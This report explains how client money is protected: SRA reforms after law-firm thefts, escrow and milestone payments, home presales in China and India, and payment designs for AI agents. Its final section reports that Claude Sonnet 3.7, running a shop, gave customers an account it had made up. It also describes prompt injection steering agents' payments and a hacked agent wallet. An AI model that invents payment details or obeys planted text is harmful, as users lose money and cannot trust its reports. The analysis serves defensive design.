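The Law Gazette reports that the expected cost to the compensation fund is £39 million, and solicitors faced a 270 per cent rise in contributions. In May 2025 the Legal Services Board (LSB) issued binding directions to the Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA) for the first time. *LSB Section 32 Directions* (2026), a review of the SRA's progress by the consultancy The Berkeley Partnership, found that investigators now confirm client balances directly with the bank in every investigation.

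The failure of PM Law, a group of firms based in Sheffield, showed the limits of that improvement. This time the SRA's investigator did get independent confirmation of the balances, but did not study the bank statements in detail and missed several obvious warning signs. A confirmed balance can include money borrowed for the day, as can a crypto exchange's proof of reserves. *Oversight regulator steps up pressure on SRA in wake of PM Law* (Rose, 2026) reports that Axiom Ince and PM Law together lost about £100 million of client money. The LSB has decided to take further enforcement action against the SRA.

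### The SRA's reforms inside law firms

The Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA)'s *Client money in legal services* (2026) sets out two main changes that the SRA decided on in June 2026. Most firms that hold client money must already get an annual report from an independent accountant, but they have to send it to the SRA only if the accountant finds serious problems. Under the new rules they would submit every report, so the SRA would at least notice if a firm had none. Legal Futures' *The questions that determine if the SRA's client money reforms will work* (2026) gives April 2027 as the starting date.

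The SRA decided not to make accountants send their reports directly to it for now, because of unresolved questions about liability and practical readiness. A firm could therefore still delay or alter a bad report. The SRA also won't require accountants to confirm balances with the bank in every case, after some respondents complained that banks could be slow to reply. Leaving this to accountants' discretion is surprising after Axiom Ince, because the bank's confirmation is the one record that the firm doesn't write. If a bank is slow, the SRA should accept a late report rather than let the accountant skip the confirmation.

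The other change would stop anyone who can take major management decisions alone from also being a compliance officer. It would apply to firms with a turnover above £600,000 or more than £2 million of client money, with some exceptions. The Law Society, which represents solicitors, replied that a dominant owner could appoint a compliance officer they can influence. This is a good objection, because the compliance officer would still depend on the owner for a salary, but a second person who knew about a theft might still report it.

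Small firms objected that they couldn't afford the change, and some said it would put them out of business. The SRA paused the change on 30 September. On 22 October it confirmed that the rules would not start in January 2027 as planned, according to *SRA pushes “proactive supervision” as it mulls compliance role reform* (Rose, 2026).

### Moving the money out of the law firm

A more radical reform would stop lawyers from holding client money. English firms can already use third-party managed accounts, though few do. An outside payment company runs the account under the supervision of the Financial Conduct Authority, the UK financial regulator. The client pays this company instead of the law firm, and the company makes payments on agreed instructions.

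In November 2024 the Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA) asked whether law firms should continue to hold client money, and called the practice inherently risky. Its wider consultation on the subject received 277 responses. The SRA's *Client money in legal services* (2025) reports that most respondents from the legal sector strongly opposed ending the practice, mainly because of cost, delay and loss of control.

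On cost, the Conveyancing Association, which represents firms handling property sales, gave two quotes that its members had received.

| Transactions a month | £500 a month plus £12 each | £120 each |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | £560 (£112 each) | £600 |
| 50 | £1,100 (£22 each) | £6,000 |
| 500 | £6,500 (£13 each) | £60,000 |

At these prices, a busy firm would pay a modest charge per transaction, while a sole practitioner would pay over £100. That would add little to the cost of buying a house but a lot to the cost of a simple will. Firms would save some money on bookkeeping, and supporters expected insurance costs to fall, so the net cost is probably lower than the table shows.

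The objection about control is strongest for house sales. When a seller has a mortgage, the buyer's solicitor sends the price to the seller's solicitor, who gives an undertaking, a promise enforceable in court, to pay off the lender. Solicitors are personally liable for their undertakings, so the Law Society argued that they could not risk promising payments that another company controls. The payment company could instead promise to pay the lender first, much as an escrow agent releases money on agreed conditions. But lenders and buyers' solicitors would have to accept that promise, and it would need a standard form before millions of pounds a day could depend on it.

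Other critics said that the reform would only move the risk. A payment company could also fail or lose money to hackers, and a few large companies would make attractive targets. The collapse of Synapse shows that this concern is reasonable. But if the payment company needs instructions from both the lawyer and the client, the lawyer can no longer empty the account alone. A lawyer could still do that with a better-run law firm account. If the company also told clients directly how much had arrived, a lawyer could not pass off a $53 million settlement as $7.25 million. Most of the benefit would disappear if the company acted on the lawyer's instructions alone.

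Experience so far is limited and mixed. Firms using managed accounts told the SRA that payments were prompt and the risk of theft lower, and one provider described its customers as delighted. Another firm said that its outside account meant more work, higher charges and longer waits. The satisfied firms chose these accounts, so firms that a rule would force to switch may have a different experience.

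In France, lawyers pay client money into central accounts run by the profession and cannot withdraw it themselves. Solicitor News reports that the SRA has suggested examining this system. The system would address the complaint that private companies would profit from client money, but England would have to create a new institution to run it.

In December 2025 the SRA postponed a decision on who should hold client money to improve the current system first, and it kept to that position in June 2026. The Berkeley Partnership has since recommended that the SRA set a timetable for the decision and consider requiring managed accounts for higher-risk firms. Starting with those firms seems better than requiring managed accounts for everyone. A firm with £50 million of client money can spread the fixed costs over many transactions, and its collapse would do far more damage than a sole practitioner's.

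The SRA had also suggested that small firms with large client balances could avoid the new limits on compliance roles by moving the money to a managed account. This would have given some firms a reason to try one, but the pause has removed that reason for now.

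## Escrow and payment by milestones

An escrow agent holds money for two sides that don't trust each other, while a custodian or a lawyer's trust account usually holds it for one.

Suppose a café owner hires a builder to refit a kitchen. If the owner pays first, the builder may disappear with the money, and if the builder works first, the owner may refuse to pay or be unable to. Each would prefer the other to go first, so a job that would benefit both may never start. Delivery versus payment solves this problem for shares by swapping them for cash at a single moment, but this doesn't work for a kitchen refit because the work is done over time.

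With escrow, the owner deposits the price with the escrow agent, and the builder confirms that it has arrived before starting work. All three sign a document setting out when the agent must pay. Good conditions need no judgement from the agent, so "a certificate signed by the named engineer" works much better than "satisfactory work". The builder does the job and sends the agent the evidence. The agent checks it against the conditions and pays the builder if they are met. If the deadline passes without the evidence, the agent refunds the owner.

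The escrow agent normally has no authority to settle a disagreement. It keeps the money until both sides sign a joint instruction or a court or arbitrator decides. If neither happens, it can start an interpleader, a lawsuit in which someone holding money they don't claim asks a court to decide who should get it. Even a party with a bad case can therefore delay payment for months, and a builder who is short of cash may accept less to get it sooner.

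An escrow agent can also steal the money it holds. In a common online fraud, a seller insists on using an escrow service that the seller secretly runs. After the buyer deposits the money, both the seller and the service stop responding.

### A $100,000 job under three arrangements

Suppose the refit costs the owner $100,000. The table shows the most each side could lose to the other, with work valued at its contract price.

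| Arrangement | Owner's greatest exposure | Builder's greatest exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Payment in advance | $100,000 | $0 |
| Payment at the end | $0 | $100,000 of work |
| Four escrowed milestones of $25,000 | $25,000 | $25,000 of work |

With milestones, the owner loses $25,000 if the agent pays for a stage that the builder never did. The builder loses $25,000 of work if the owner wrongly blocks a payment. Both figures assume that the work in each stage is worth the payment for it and that the injured side stops after the first problem. They exclude delay and the cost of finding a replacement.

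Milestones limit how much is at stake at any one time, while escrow ensures that the money for a stage exists before the builder starts on it. The owner could deposit $25,000 at a time and keep the rest for other uses, but then the builder might order materials for the third stage and find that the owner can't fund that stage.

Smaller milestones reduce the exposure further but require more inspections. If each inspection costs $500, four cost $2,000 and ten cost $5,000.

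### Milestones that pay too much too early

Equal payments are a mistake if the stages don't cost the same. Suppose the whole refit costs the builder $80,000, but the first stage, stripping out the old kitchen, costs only $10,000.

| Stage | Cost to builder | Payment | Profit so far | Further profit from finishing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $10,000 | $25,000 | $15,000 | $5,000 |
| 2 | $20,000 | $25,000 | $20,000 | $0 |
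| 3 | $25,000 | $25,000 | $20,000 | $0 |
| 4 | $25,000 | $25,000 | $20,000 | |

A builder who removes some cupboards in the first stage and then leaves earns $15,000. Staying for the other three stages adds only $5,000, so a small rise in the price of materials would make leaving more profitable. After the second stage, the builder's only reasons to finish are reputation and the threat of a lawsuit. The owner still has $50,000 in escrow, but a new builder would charge $62,500 for the remaining work at the same markup.

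The owner could instead pay each stage's cost plus the same 25 per cent markup, which comes to $12,500, $25,000, $31,250 and $31,250. The builder would then gain something from every stage. But the builder knows the costs and the owner usually doesn't. Asking several builders to price each stage separately helps, because a quote with an unusually expensive first stage stands out.

### Who certifies the work

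If an escrow agent pays whenever it receives a signed certificate, whoever signs the certificate controls the money. Choosing the certifier is therefore at least as important as choosing the agent.

Having the owner certify the work costs the least, and the owner knows best what the café needs. But the owner can refuse to approve good work to force a discount. If a dispute would cost the builder $8,000 in fees and lost time, the builder is better off accepting a $5,000 cut than fighting it. Many contracts limit this by treating silence as approval, so the agent pays after, say, ten days unless the owner objects in writing.

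An independent engineer has less reason to cheat and can judge things the owner can't, such as wiring, but has to visit before the plaster covers it. The engineer may favor whoever chooses and pays them. A joint appointment, with a fee that doesn't depend on the result, reduces this problem.

An arbitrator hears evidence from both sides, which is fairer but much too slow and expensive to use at every stage, so arbitration works better as a backup. If the loser pays the costs, an owner has less to gain from rejecting good work.

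Some payment systems now use software, which is fast and cheap, to release escrow for AI agents. Software can confirm that a courier scanned a parcel at an address, but not that the parcel contained an oven. A programmer who knows which tests trigger payment can write code that passes them and does little else. In effect, whoever writes the test or supplies the data certifies that the milestone has been met.

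### Retention money

Some defects appear only after everyone has signed. Construction customers therefore often hold back part of each payment, commonly 3 to 5 per cent, until the builder has fixed any defects. On the $100,000 refit, a 5 per cent retention comes to $5,000. The owner might pay $2,500 of that when the builder finishes and the other $2,500 a year later.

The retention gives the builder a reason to come back and fix a leaking pipe. But the customer usually keeps the money in its own bank account, so the builder is an unsecured creditor if the customer becomes insolvent. Subcontractors are especially exposed, because a main contractor may hold retentions from dozens of them and use the money to run its business.

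In March 2026 the UK government announced that it would ban retentions in construction contracts. It had consulted on two options, a ban or some protection for the money, such as a separate bank account (Fenwick Elliott, *Retentions to be banned*). According to Wright (2026), in *Government proposes a ban on retentions*, 87 per cent of respondents favoured reform. RICS, the surveyors' professional body, reports that the King's Speech in May included a bill containing the ban.

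A separate account seems better for large contracts, because it removes the insolvency risk and still gives the builder a reason to return. For a subcontractor owed £800, a separate account could cost more than the money it protects, so banning retentions makes more sense. Customers who can no longer hold retentions will probably ask for insurance or bonds against defects instead, and builders will pass on some of that cost.

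### China's payments for unbuilt flats

China used staged payments for housing on a large scale. In the 2010s, developers sold more than 90 per cent of new homes before finishing them, according to *Haste or Waste?* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2024). Under a 1994 law, a developer could start selling once it had paid for the land, obtained its permits and spent at least 25 per cent of the construction budget. It could use the buyers' money only for that project.

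Chinese buyers of unfinished flats typically had to cover the whole price up front, with a down payment from savings and a mortgage for the rest, so they could spend years repaying a loan before the flat was built. American buyers usually put down 5 to 10 per cent and started paying their mortgages when the home was finished.

A supervised bank account was supposed to provide the protection. *China's "Stop-Paying-the-Loans" Phenomenon* (Ye, 2022) describes the rules in Guangdong province, where a local housing office had to approve each payment to the developer before the bank made it. Other provinces used similar systems. On paper, this was an escrow with milestones, with the bank as holder and the housing office as certifier.

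On 30 June 2022, more than 900 people who had bought flats in an Evergrande development in the city of Jingdezhen announced that they would stop paying their mortgages. Evergrande, once China's largest developer by assets, had defaulted the year before. Work on the site had stopped on 1 June, and the buyers gave the developer until 20 October to resume it fully. Within two weeks, buyers at 101 projects in 47 cities had issued similar notices. GlobalCapital's *China homebuyer revolt calls for big intervention* cites an estimate by the bank ANZ that about 1.5 trillion yuan of mortgages, or $220 billion, could be at risk. Nobody published an official count of unfinished homes. The Standard's *China support for unfinished housing projects doubles to 4 trillion yuan* cites an estimate by the bank Nomura that developers had sold 20 million homes they had not yet built.

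### Why supervision failed

Chen and colleagues collected 792 government documents on presales from 270 cities and found that 78 per cent of the cities didn't supervise the money in 2010. By 2017 the figure had fallen to 36 per cent. National rules on the accounts came only in February 2022.

Even strict rules left developers with a lot of free cash. Suppose a developer sells all the flats in a building for 1 billion yuan. Construction costs 450 million yuan, and a third of the work is done, so the rest will cost 300 million. The strictest cities made developers deposit somewhat more than 110 per cent of the remaining cost, or about 330 million yuan. The developer could spend the other 670 million elsewhere, such as on the next plot of land. It would earn nothing more from selling flats in the building but would still have to pay to finish it. The developer would be like the builder who has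 already made the whole profit halfway through the job, except that it could also try to get at the 330 million.

One way to do this was to collude with the construction company. Caixin's *Local Governments Take Control of Evergrande's Revenue From Home Presales* (2021) describes how the company would certify that it needed money for building materials, which officials regarded as a proper purpose. Once the money left the account, the company and the developer split it as agreed. A source close to Evergrande's management said some of its projects had moved money this way. In cities with lax supervision, developers could simply falsify applications. Officials should have inspected the building instead of relying on documents written by people who would share the money.

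Some money never reached the supervised accounts. Sixth Tone, a Chinese news site, reported that a project called Qifucheng, in the city of Zhengzhou, sold flats before its accounts existed. The local housing authority refused to publish details of the accounts, saying it would need permission from the banks and the developer, so buyers whose money was missing couldn't check the records that would have shown where it went.

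The banks also had little reason to be careful, because buyers still owed their mortgages if the developer stopped building. A buyer who got a court to cancel the purchase could cancel the loan too, leaving the developer to repay the bank. But if the developer was bankrupt, the buyer would lose the down payment and every instalment already paid. Ye argues that banks and supervising agencies should be liable to buyers for releasing money improperly. She also warns that each extra approval gives an official another opportunity for corruption. Her remedy seems right, because a certifier who has to repay the money will inspect the building more carefully. Xi'an had already adopted a version of it for banks. Yicai Global's *China's Xi'an Moves to Avert Risk From Unfinished Homes With Escrow Accounts* reports that a bank that releases presale money without permission must recover it or pay compensation.

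### Tightening the accounts too late

Local governments began taking control of Evergrande's presale money in August 2021. They opened new accounts in their own names instead of the developer's, asked to see construction contracts before paying and, in several cities, sent officials to the building sites. It would be better to have these checks from the start.

But by then developers depended on the money. The Reserve Bank of Australia's *Evolving Financial Stress in China's Property Development Sector* (2022) describes how many local governments restricted withdrawals by all developers in 2021, mostly by enforcing existing rules. This cut off an important source of funding and added to the developers' distress. Each city had good reason to protect its own buyers, but a developer that had used one project's money to finish another could no longer finish either project.

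In November 2022 regulators changed direction and let developers withdraw some of the money if a bank guaranteed its return. Cities hesitated to allow this because they feared too little would be left to finish the homes, according to Caixin's *China's Local Officials Balk at Releasing Pre-Sale Funds to Developers* (2023).

The state eventually arranged new loans. By October 2025, banks had approved more than 7 trillion yuan (nearly $1 trillion) for projects on a government "whitelist". China Daily reported that, according to the housing ministry, builders had completed 7.5 million previously unfinished homes. Completing them was an achievement, but supervising the accounts would have been less expensive than borrowing again to build what buyers had already paid for.

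To measure how much supervision would have helped, Chen and colleagues scored the strictness of each city's rules from 0 to 1 and used complaints on a government website to identify 2,330 unfinished projects begun between 2010 and 2017. Comparing cities as their rules changed, they found fewer unfinished projects under stricter supervision. They estimate that raising the average score from 0.22 to 0.8 would have cut the number by 58 per cent without slowing new construction. It is believable that stricter supervision reduced the number, and they found no sign that cities brought in other housing policies at the same time. The 58 per cent is much less certain, because it extrapolates to rules far stricter than most cities had, and because the scores measure the written rules and not how well officials enforced them.

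### China's 2026 reforms

Under changes China made on 28 August 2026, developers must finish a building's main structure before selling flats in it, and all the buyers' money must go into supervised accounts. Banks may pay out the mortgage on a presold flat only after the authorities have registered the project as complete, as CCPIT's *China issues reforms in home sales and property financing* (2026) sets out.

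The mortgage rule probably matters most. Suppose a buyer pays 200,000 yuan down on a 1 million yuan flat. Under the old system, the buyer could owe the full price on an unfinished building. Now the buyer risks at most the down payment until the flat is complete, and the supervised account should protect some of that.

Developers will have to borrow more to replace the missing mortgage money. A single lead bank will arrange each project's loans and watch its accounts. Repayment of the principal should normally start only after completion, according to *植德不动产月报* (2026), a monthly digest from the Chinese law firm Merits & Tree. The bank supervising the money will therefore have its own loan at risk if building stops, a risk the mortgage banks largely didn't face.

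Making developers wait longer for buyers' money raises their borrowing costs. Caixin's *China Shifts Toward Completed Home Sales to Curb Risks* (2025) estimates that each extra year adds 40 to 50 million yuan in interest on a 1 billion yuan loan. Chen and colleagues also found that requiring developers to build more before selling is associated with slower construction, whereas supervising the money is not. Slower construction would have been a strong objection in 2010, when Chinese cities were short of housing, but it is a weaker one now, with the floor area of new homes sold down by more than a tenth in the first seven months of 2026.

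Projects that already had planning permits keep the old presale conditions and account rules, so buyers in those buildings will depend on the old supervision for some years. In *房地产新政策解读*, an analysis for a Chinese rating agency, Ma (2026) expects the reforms to strain developers' cash in the short run and says that local enforcement is still untested. Enforcement is the main doubt because the 1994 law already forbade developers to spend buyers' money elsewhere.

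### India's 70 per cent rule

Indian buyers had similar problems. Before 2016, many developers let buyers either pay as construction advanced or pay almost everything within about a month of booking, often at a large discount. The discount was in effect interest on a loan from the buyer. Developers often spent the money on other projects, and one developer, Unitech, left more than 20,000 buyers waiting for delayed homes.

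The Real Estate (Regulation and Development) Act, known as RERA, passed in March 2016 and came fully into force in May 2017. A developer must put 70 per cent of what buyers pay into a separate account for that project and may spend it only on land and construction. Before each withdrawal, an engineer, an architect and a chartered accountant must certify that the amount is in proportion to the work completed.

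Suppose a project will cost 500 million rupees and buyers have paid 300 million. The developer puts 210 million in the account and can use the other 90 million freely. If the three professionals certify that the project is 30 per cent complete, the developer can withdraw up to 150 million in total. If they falsely certify 40 per cent, the developer can withdraw another 50 million.

Using three certifiers makes this harder, because the engineer and architect can judge the building while the accountant checks the spending. But the developer normally hires all three. The law also requires annual audits and quarterly progress reports that buyers can read online, and it sets penalties of up to 10 per cent of the project's cost. Buyers can also claim a refund with interest if the developer misses the promised date.

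Setting the share at 70 per cent of receipts is simple, but it doesn't guarantee enough money to finish the project. If all the flats in this project sell for 600 million rupees, the account will receive 420 million, which is 80 million less than the cost. China's strictest cities instead tied the deposit to the remaining cost, which better serves the goal of finishing the project but relies on an honest cost estimate.

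### What RERA changed

The best evidence comes from *Accountable Developers, Accessible Homes* (Agarwal, Fan and colleagues, 2025), which uses the different dates on which Indian states adopted RERA to estimate its effect. The paper covers 13,357 housing projects in 12 cities, and on average the projects finished 14 months late. After a state adopted RERA, delays fell by 5.1 months for projects registered under the law and rose by 3.7 months for those outside it.

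Mortgage data also support this. At one of India's largest banks, the chance that a new mortgage would default within a year fell by about 1.3 percentage points after RERA. Lending rose by around 4 per cent, mainly for new homes and to first-time borrowers. Buyers and the bank both seem to have trusted unfinished buildings more.

This is good evidence that the law as a whole helped, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the 70 per cent account, because the law also introduced registration, public reporting and penalties. Developers also had a new reason to promise later completion dates, which would reduce measured delays even if nobody built any faster. Some may also have moved workers and money from unregistered projects to registered ones. If so, part of the 5.1 months came from making buyers in unregistered projects wait longer.

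Industry figures are less informative. IBEF's *86% housing projects launched between July 2017-December 2018 are completed* reports a count by the property consultancy Anarock of 1,642 projects in seven cities. About 230 were still unfinished, and the count does not compare these projects with earlier ones. The rating agency ICRA says in *Regulatory reforms drive gradual easing of stalled inventory* (2026) that far fewer projects have become stalled since 2018, and credits both RERA and the departure of weaker developers.

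Agarwal and colleagues found that a standard measure of concentration by firm size fell by 15 per cent under the 70 per cent rule. More developers left the market, but even more entered. They attribute this to small developers no longer needing a famous name to persuade buyers that they will finish. The findings contradict ABP Live's opinion article *Real Estate Act 2016*, which blames the rule for consolidation in the industry. Critics had also worried that the account would favour large developers, which can borrow more easily. Enforcement still varies between states, and complaints can take a long time to resolve, according to Outlook India's *RERA At 10*.

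### Work that suits milestones

Milestones work best when the customer can divide a job into stages, an outsider can check each one, and somebody else could take over if the contractor left. Road building meets all three conditions because an engineer can measure a finished kilometre, cars can use it, and another company can build the next one. Translating a book by chapters is similar, although a reviewer has to read the translation, not just count its pages.

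Milestone payments are harder to use for a bridge, because a half-built bridge can't carry traffic. They can still work if the plans are good enough for a second builder to continue, but the customer should expect to pay extra for changing builders and hold back enough money to cover it.

Milestones work badly for research. Nobody knows in advance how many experiments a discovery will take, so a funder usually ends up paying for reports, which a team can deliver on time without learning anything. In security work, a program can pass every test on the day of delivery and still contain a flaw that nobody finds for two years. A long retention helps a little, but few contractors can wait that long for much of their fee.

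Milestone payments can work even less well in investment management, because a milestone may change how the manager behaves. Suppose a client promises $25,000 from escrow once a portfolio has gained 10 per cent. The manager can put everything into one risky bet, collect the fee if it wins and leave the client with the loss if it doesn't. An independent certifier wouldn't prevent this, because the certifier would only check whether the portfolio had gained 10 per cent.

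For work like this, customers are usually better off paying for time in short periods and keeping the right to stop. A funder who pays a researcher $10,000 a month risks about that much before deciding whether to continue, and nobody has to certify a discovery.

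## Payment and escrow systems built for AI agents

An AI agent's payment method largely determines how much of its user's money it can lose. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (Gong, 2026) defines financial agents by their power to spend rather than by their intelligence. A simple script that can spend from a wallet may therefore count, while an advanced customer-service bot that can't commit anyone to anything does not.

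### Three ways to let an agent spend

Suppose Priya has $10,000 in an account and asks an agent to buy her an office chair by Friday for at most $300. She can let it pay in three ways.

| Design | What the agent gets | Most it can lose by acting alone |
|---|---|---|
| Full control | The signing key to her wallet, or a full login to her account | $10,000 |
| Limited credential | Permission to pay one named shop up to $300 by Friday | $300 |
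| Proposal only | Nothing; Priya or a separate system makes the payment | $0 |

Full control is the easiest design to build, because the agent never has to wait for anyone. US rules would treat an investment adviser whose login gave full control of a client's account as having custody. *TessPay* (Goenka, Pathak and Asthana, 2026) warns that a single prompt injection could cause a catastrophic loss. A prompt injection is text planted in a web page or message that the agent obeys as if its user had written it, so a thief could take the money without stealing the key.

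A limited credential still allows any loss that its limits don't cover. If Priya caps the amount but not the payee, the agent can send $300 to a thief. If she caps each payment at $300 but sets no total, it can make 33 payments and spend $9,900. Someone other than the agent also has to enforce the limits, because the agent can misread or ignore an instruction to "spend no more than $300".

If the agent can only propose purchases, Priya's safety depends on what the approver checks. A person who approves 50 purchases a day will probably stop reading the details. A false description from the agent can also fool an approver who sees nothing else, much as a false display fooled the signers at Bybit. Getting the price and the payee's details directly from the shop helps prevent this.

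### Card tokens and signed mandates

Card networks mostly offer limited credentials. A card token substitutes for the card number and works only under set conditions, and the issuer can cancel it without replacing the card. The cardholder's bank holds or lends the money and decides whether to approve each payment. PYMNTS's *Mastercard Backs Tokenized Card Payments for Agentic Commerce* (2026) reports that Mastercard wants shopping agents to use tokenised versions of the cards their users choose.

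Zhang, Xiang and colleagues (2026) argue in *SoK*, a survey of agent payments, that card systems suit frequent small payments badly because each one needs its own authorisation. This is a drawback for an agent that buys data a cent at a time, but an advantage when it buys a $300 chair, because the bank can refuse the payment. Cardholders can also dispute a payment afterwards, whereas stablecoin transfers are usually final.

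Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) is a format for signed permissions called mandates. It doesn't hold or move money. *Quantifying Trust* (Hua, Peng and colleagues, 2026) describes its two modes. If the buyer is present, the agent only proposes the purchase. The shop signs an exact list of the items, and the buyer approves it in a Cart Mandate. A buyer who will be away signs an Intent Mandate in advance, which sets the conditions the agent must meet. Payment companies receive a separate Payment Mandate showing that an agent was involved.

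Mastercard's Verifiable Intent works similarly. The user signs either the final purchase or limits within which the agent may act. If the user signs limits, the agent produces two documents, one with the payment details for the card network and one with the order for the shop. The network and the shop can each check their own document without seeing all of the other's information.

Signed mandates are good evidence of what the user allowed, which should help in a dispute, but they are much weaker evidence of whether the agent chose well. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents*, cite research in which text written by a merchant steered an agent's shopping decision, and the transaction was still valid under AP2. Similarly, a custodian may settle a fund manager's purchase of a $100 share for $110 because the manager was authorized to make the trade.

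### x402 and agent wallets

The x402 protocol, which the crypto company Coinbase introduced in 2025, lets software pay for a single request to a website. The agent asks for data, and the server replies with a price and a payment address. The agent repeats the request with a signed payment attached. A company called a facilitator checks the signature and submits the transfer to the blockchain, usually in the stablecoin USDC. The server then sends the data.

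Each signed payment names the recipient, the amount and a period of validity, and works only once. Whoever has the signing key chooses these terms, so they do not limit an agent that has the key. It can keep signing payments until the wallet is empty. x402 can therefore fit any of the three designs, depending on the wallet used with it.

Zhang and colleagues compare wallets by where they enforce spending limits. A token's owner can grant the agent an allowance, and the token's software then blocks any spending above it. An ordinary allowance doesn't restrict who receives the tokens. A smart wallet is a program on the blockchain that can check each payment against more detailed rules, such as a daily limit, but these rules protect the owner only if the agent can't change them.

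| System | Who holds the money | What enforces the limit | Design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card token | The cardholder's bank | The bank and card network | Limited credential |
| AP2 or Verifiable Intent, user approves the final purchase | A bank or wallet provider | Whoever checks the signatures before paying | Proposal only |
| AP2 or Verifiable Intent, user sets conditions in advance | A bank or wallet provider | Whoever checks the signatures before paying | Limited credential |
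| x402, agent has the key to an ordinary wallet | The agent | Nothing except the balance | Full control |
| x402, smart wallet with rules the agent can't change | The owner's smart wallet | The wallet's software | Limited credential |

In late 2026 the card companies were expanding in both kinds of payment system. Mastercard and Alchemy, which provides blockchain infrastructure, announced a payment option for agents in September (PYMNTS's *Mastercard and Alchemy Partner to Enable Everyday Agentic Payments*, 2026). By early November Mastercard also had partnerships with OpenAI and Tencent (PYMNTS's *Mastercard Forms OpenAI and Tencent Partnerships to Drive Agentic Commerce*, 2026). On 22 November the head of Visa's crypto unit announced a new version of Visa CLI, its wallet for agents (PYMNTS's *Visa Uses Payment Credentials to Verify AI Agents*, 2026). These partnerships and launches show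 that large companies take agent payments seriously, but not how often people use them or how much money goes missing.

### Two trials and a theft

In spring 2025, Anthropic let its model Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in its San Francisco office for about a month. The model chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems, posed as the wholesaler and its staff stocked the shelves, so people had to carry out every order. By Anthropic's account, the shop started with about $1,000 and ended with less than $800. The model had sold metal cubes at a loss and let customers talk it into discounts.

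For a while it also told customers to pay into an account it had made up. Having people carry out the agent's orders doesn't prevent this kind of mistake, because the money never arrives. Setting the payment details in the checkout system, where the model can't change them, would address it.

In October 2025 the research company Nof1 put up $10,000 of its own money for each of six AI models to trade crypto derivatives on an exchange called Hyperliquid. The models could open, hold and close positions, but they had no command for sending money elsewhere, and none could lose more than its $10,000. When the contest ended in early November, Alibaba's Qwen3 Max had gained about 22 per cent, OpenAI's GPT-5 had lost about 63 per cent, and four of the six models had lost money. GPT-5's result is a clear example of an agent losing most of an account through trades it had permission to make. The contest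 shows little about which model trades best, because it lasted only a few weeks, and current models are much stronger.

In March 2025, a hacker stole 55.5 ether, worth about $106,000, through an AI agent called aixbt, which posted about crypto on social media and could spend from a wallet. The hacker got into the dashboard that the agent's operators used to control it and queued two instructions, and the wallet sent the ether. The agent's developer said that the hacker had not tricked the AI itself. This distinction made little difference to the wallet's owners, since no limit on payees or amounts stopped the transfer. A rule limiting the wallet to $1,000 a day in payments to new addresses would have reduced the first day's loss by 99 per cent, provided that nobody could change the rule from the same dashboard.

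### The Agentic Risk Standard

An agent can stay within its spending limit and still pay another agent for work that never arrives. Hua and colleagues proposed the Agentic Risk Standard in April 2026 to address this problem. It combines escrow for an agent's fee with insurance for any money the agent has to handle. Three of the seven researchers work at t54.ai, which publishes the code, or at Virtuals, which runs an escrow system for agents, so those three have an interest in the standard's adoption.

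In one example, Andy asks his assistant agent to exchange $10 for Canadian dollars. The assistant finds a business agent to do it. The two agents negotiate a $2 fee and both sign an agreement that sets out the task, the deadline and how the result will be judged. Every later step has to refer to that agreement, so neither side can change the terms.

The $2 fee goes into escrow. This would be enough if Andy had ordered a slide deck, because he would risk only the fee. But the business agent needs the $10 before it can exchange it. It therefore asks an underwriter, a company that insures the job, for cover. The underwriter offers it for a premium of $0.20 if the business agent puts up $1 as collateral. Andy pays the premium and the business agent locks up the $1. If either refuses, Andy must sign a statement accepting the whole risk before the job can go ahead.

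The system then releases the $10 if the assistant and either Andy or the underwriter approve. The business agent makes the exchange and submits the bank's receipt. An evaluator compares the receipt with the agreement and decides whether the business agent gets its fee. If the $10 is lost in a way the policy covers, Andy files a claim.

| | The exchange succeeds | The $10 disappears |
|---|---|---|
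| Andy | Gets his Canadian dollars and pays $2.20 | Gets back the $10 and the fee, but not the $0.20 premium |
| Business agent | Earns $2 and gets back its $1 | Loses its $1 and the fee, but may have the $10 |
| Underwriter | Earns $0.20 | Loses $8.80 |

At these prices, the underwriter breaks even if about one job in 45 fails. The business agent can gain $9 by stealing the money or $2 by doing the job. Unless the underwriter asks for far more collateral, only the agent's reputation and the threat of legal action make doing the job more profitable than stealing.

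A custodian could avoid most of this risk in a currency exchange by swapping the two currencies through delivery versus payment. Insurance is more useful when no such swap is possible, such as when an agent has to pay a supplier in advance.

The evaluator has the same power as the engineer who certifies a builder's work. The standard specifies when the evaluator must decide and what follows from the decision, but each agreement must include its own criteria for judging the work. These are easy to write for a bank receipt but hard to write for a legal opinion.

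The standard is supposed to work alongside the other systems. AP2 or Verifiable Intent would establish that the user allowed the job, the standard would determine when to release each sum, and x402 or a bank would move it.

### What the simulation assumes

Hua and colleagues tested the insurance part by simulating 5,000 jobs. They say they didn't try to match real failure rates. The typical job involved about $55 of the user's money, though a few involved much more, and the average chance of failure was 15 per cent. A failed job lost all the money. Each user estimated the risk from 100 past jobs, with some error, and bought insurance if the expected loss was greater than the premium.

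The underwriter asked for more collateral on riskier jobs and set the premium to cover what the collateral didn't. On a $100 job with a 15 per cent chance of failure and $50 of collateral, the underwriter would pay the remaining $50 if the job failed, so its expected loss is $7.50. A 60 per cent markup brings the premium to $12.

In the simulation, business agents often refused to post collateral. The chance that they agreed fell from 90 per cent when the underwriter required almost none to 10 per cent when it required the full amount. After a refusal, the user cancelled half the time and otherwise went ahead uninsured.

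With no markup, users insured 44.6 per cent of jobs and their average loss fell by 61 per cent. With a markup of 100 per cent, they insured 12.6 per cent of jobs and their average loss fell by 24 per cent. Between 12 and 23 per cent of failures never happened, mainly because collateral requirements stopped risky jobs from starting.

The 61 per cent figure overstates the benefit because the formula for users' losses leaves out the premiums they paid. A user who pays $7.50 to avoid an expected loss of $15 is only $7.50 better off, and that gain comes from the business agent's collateral.

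An underwriter surely needs a markup to survive, as the researchers conclude, but the underwriter's $1,412 loss without one is weak evidence for this. By their formulas, an underwriter with accurate estimates breaks even on average without a markup, so the loss was probably bad luck with a few large jobs. In a more informative test, the researchers made the underwriter miss every risky job. Insurance was then cheap, 82 per cent of users bought it, and the underwriter lost more than $67,000. High demand for an agent's insurance can therefore be a sign that the insurer has misjudged the risk.

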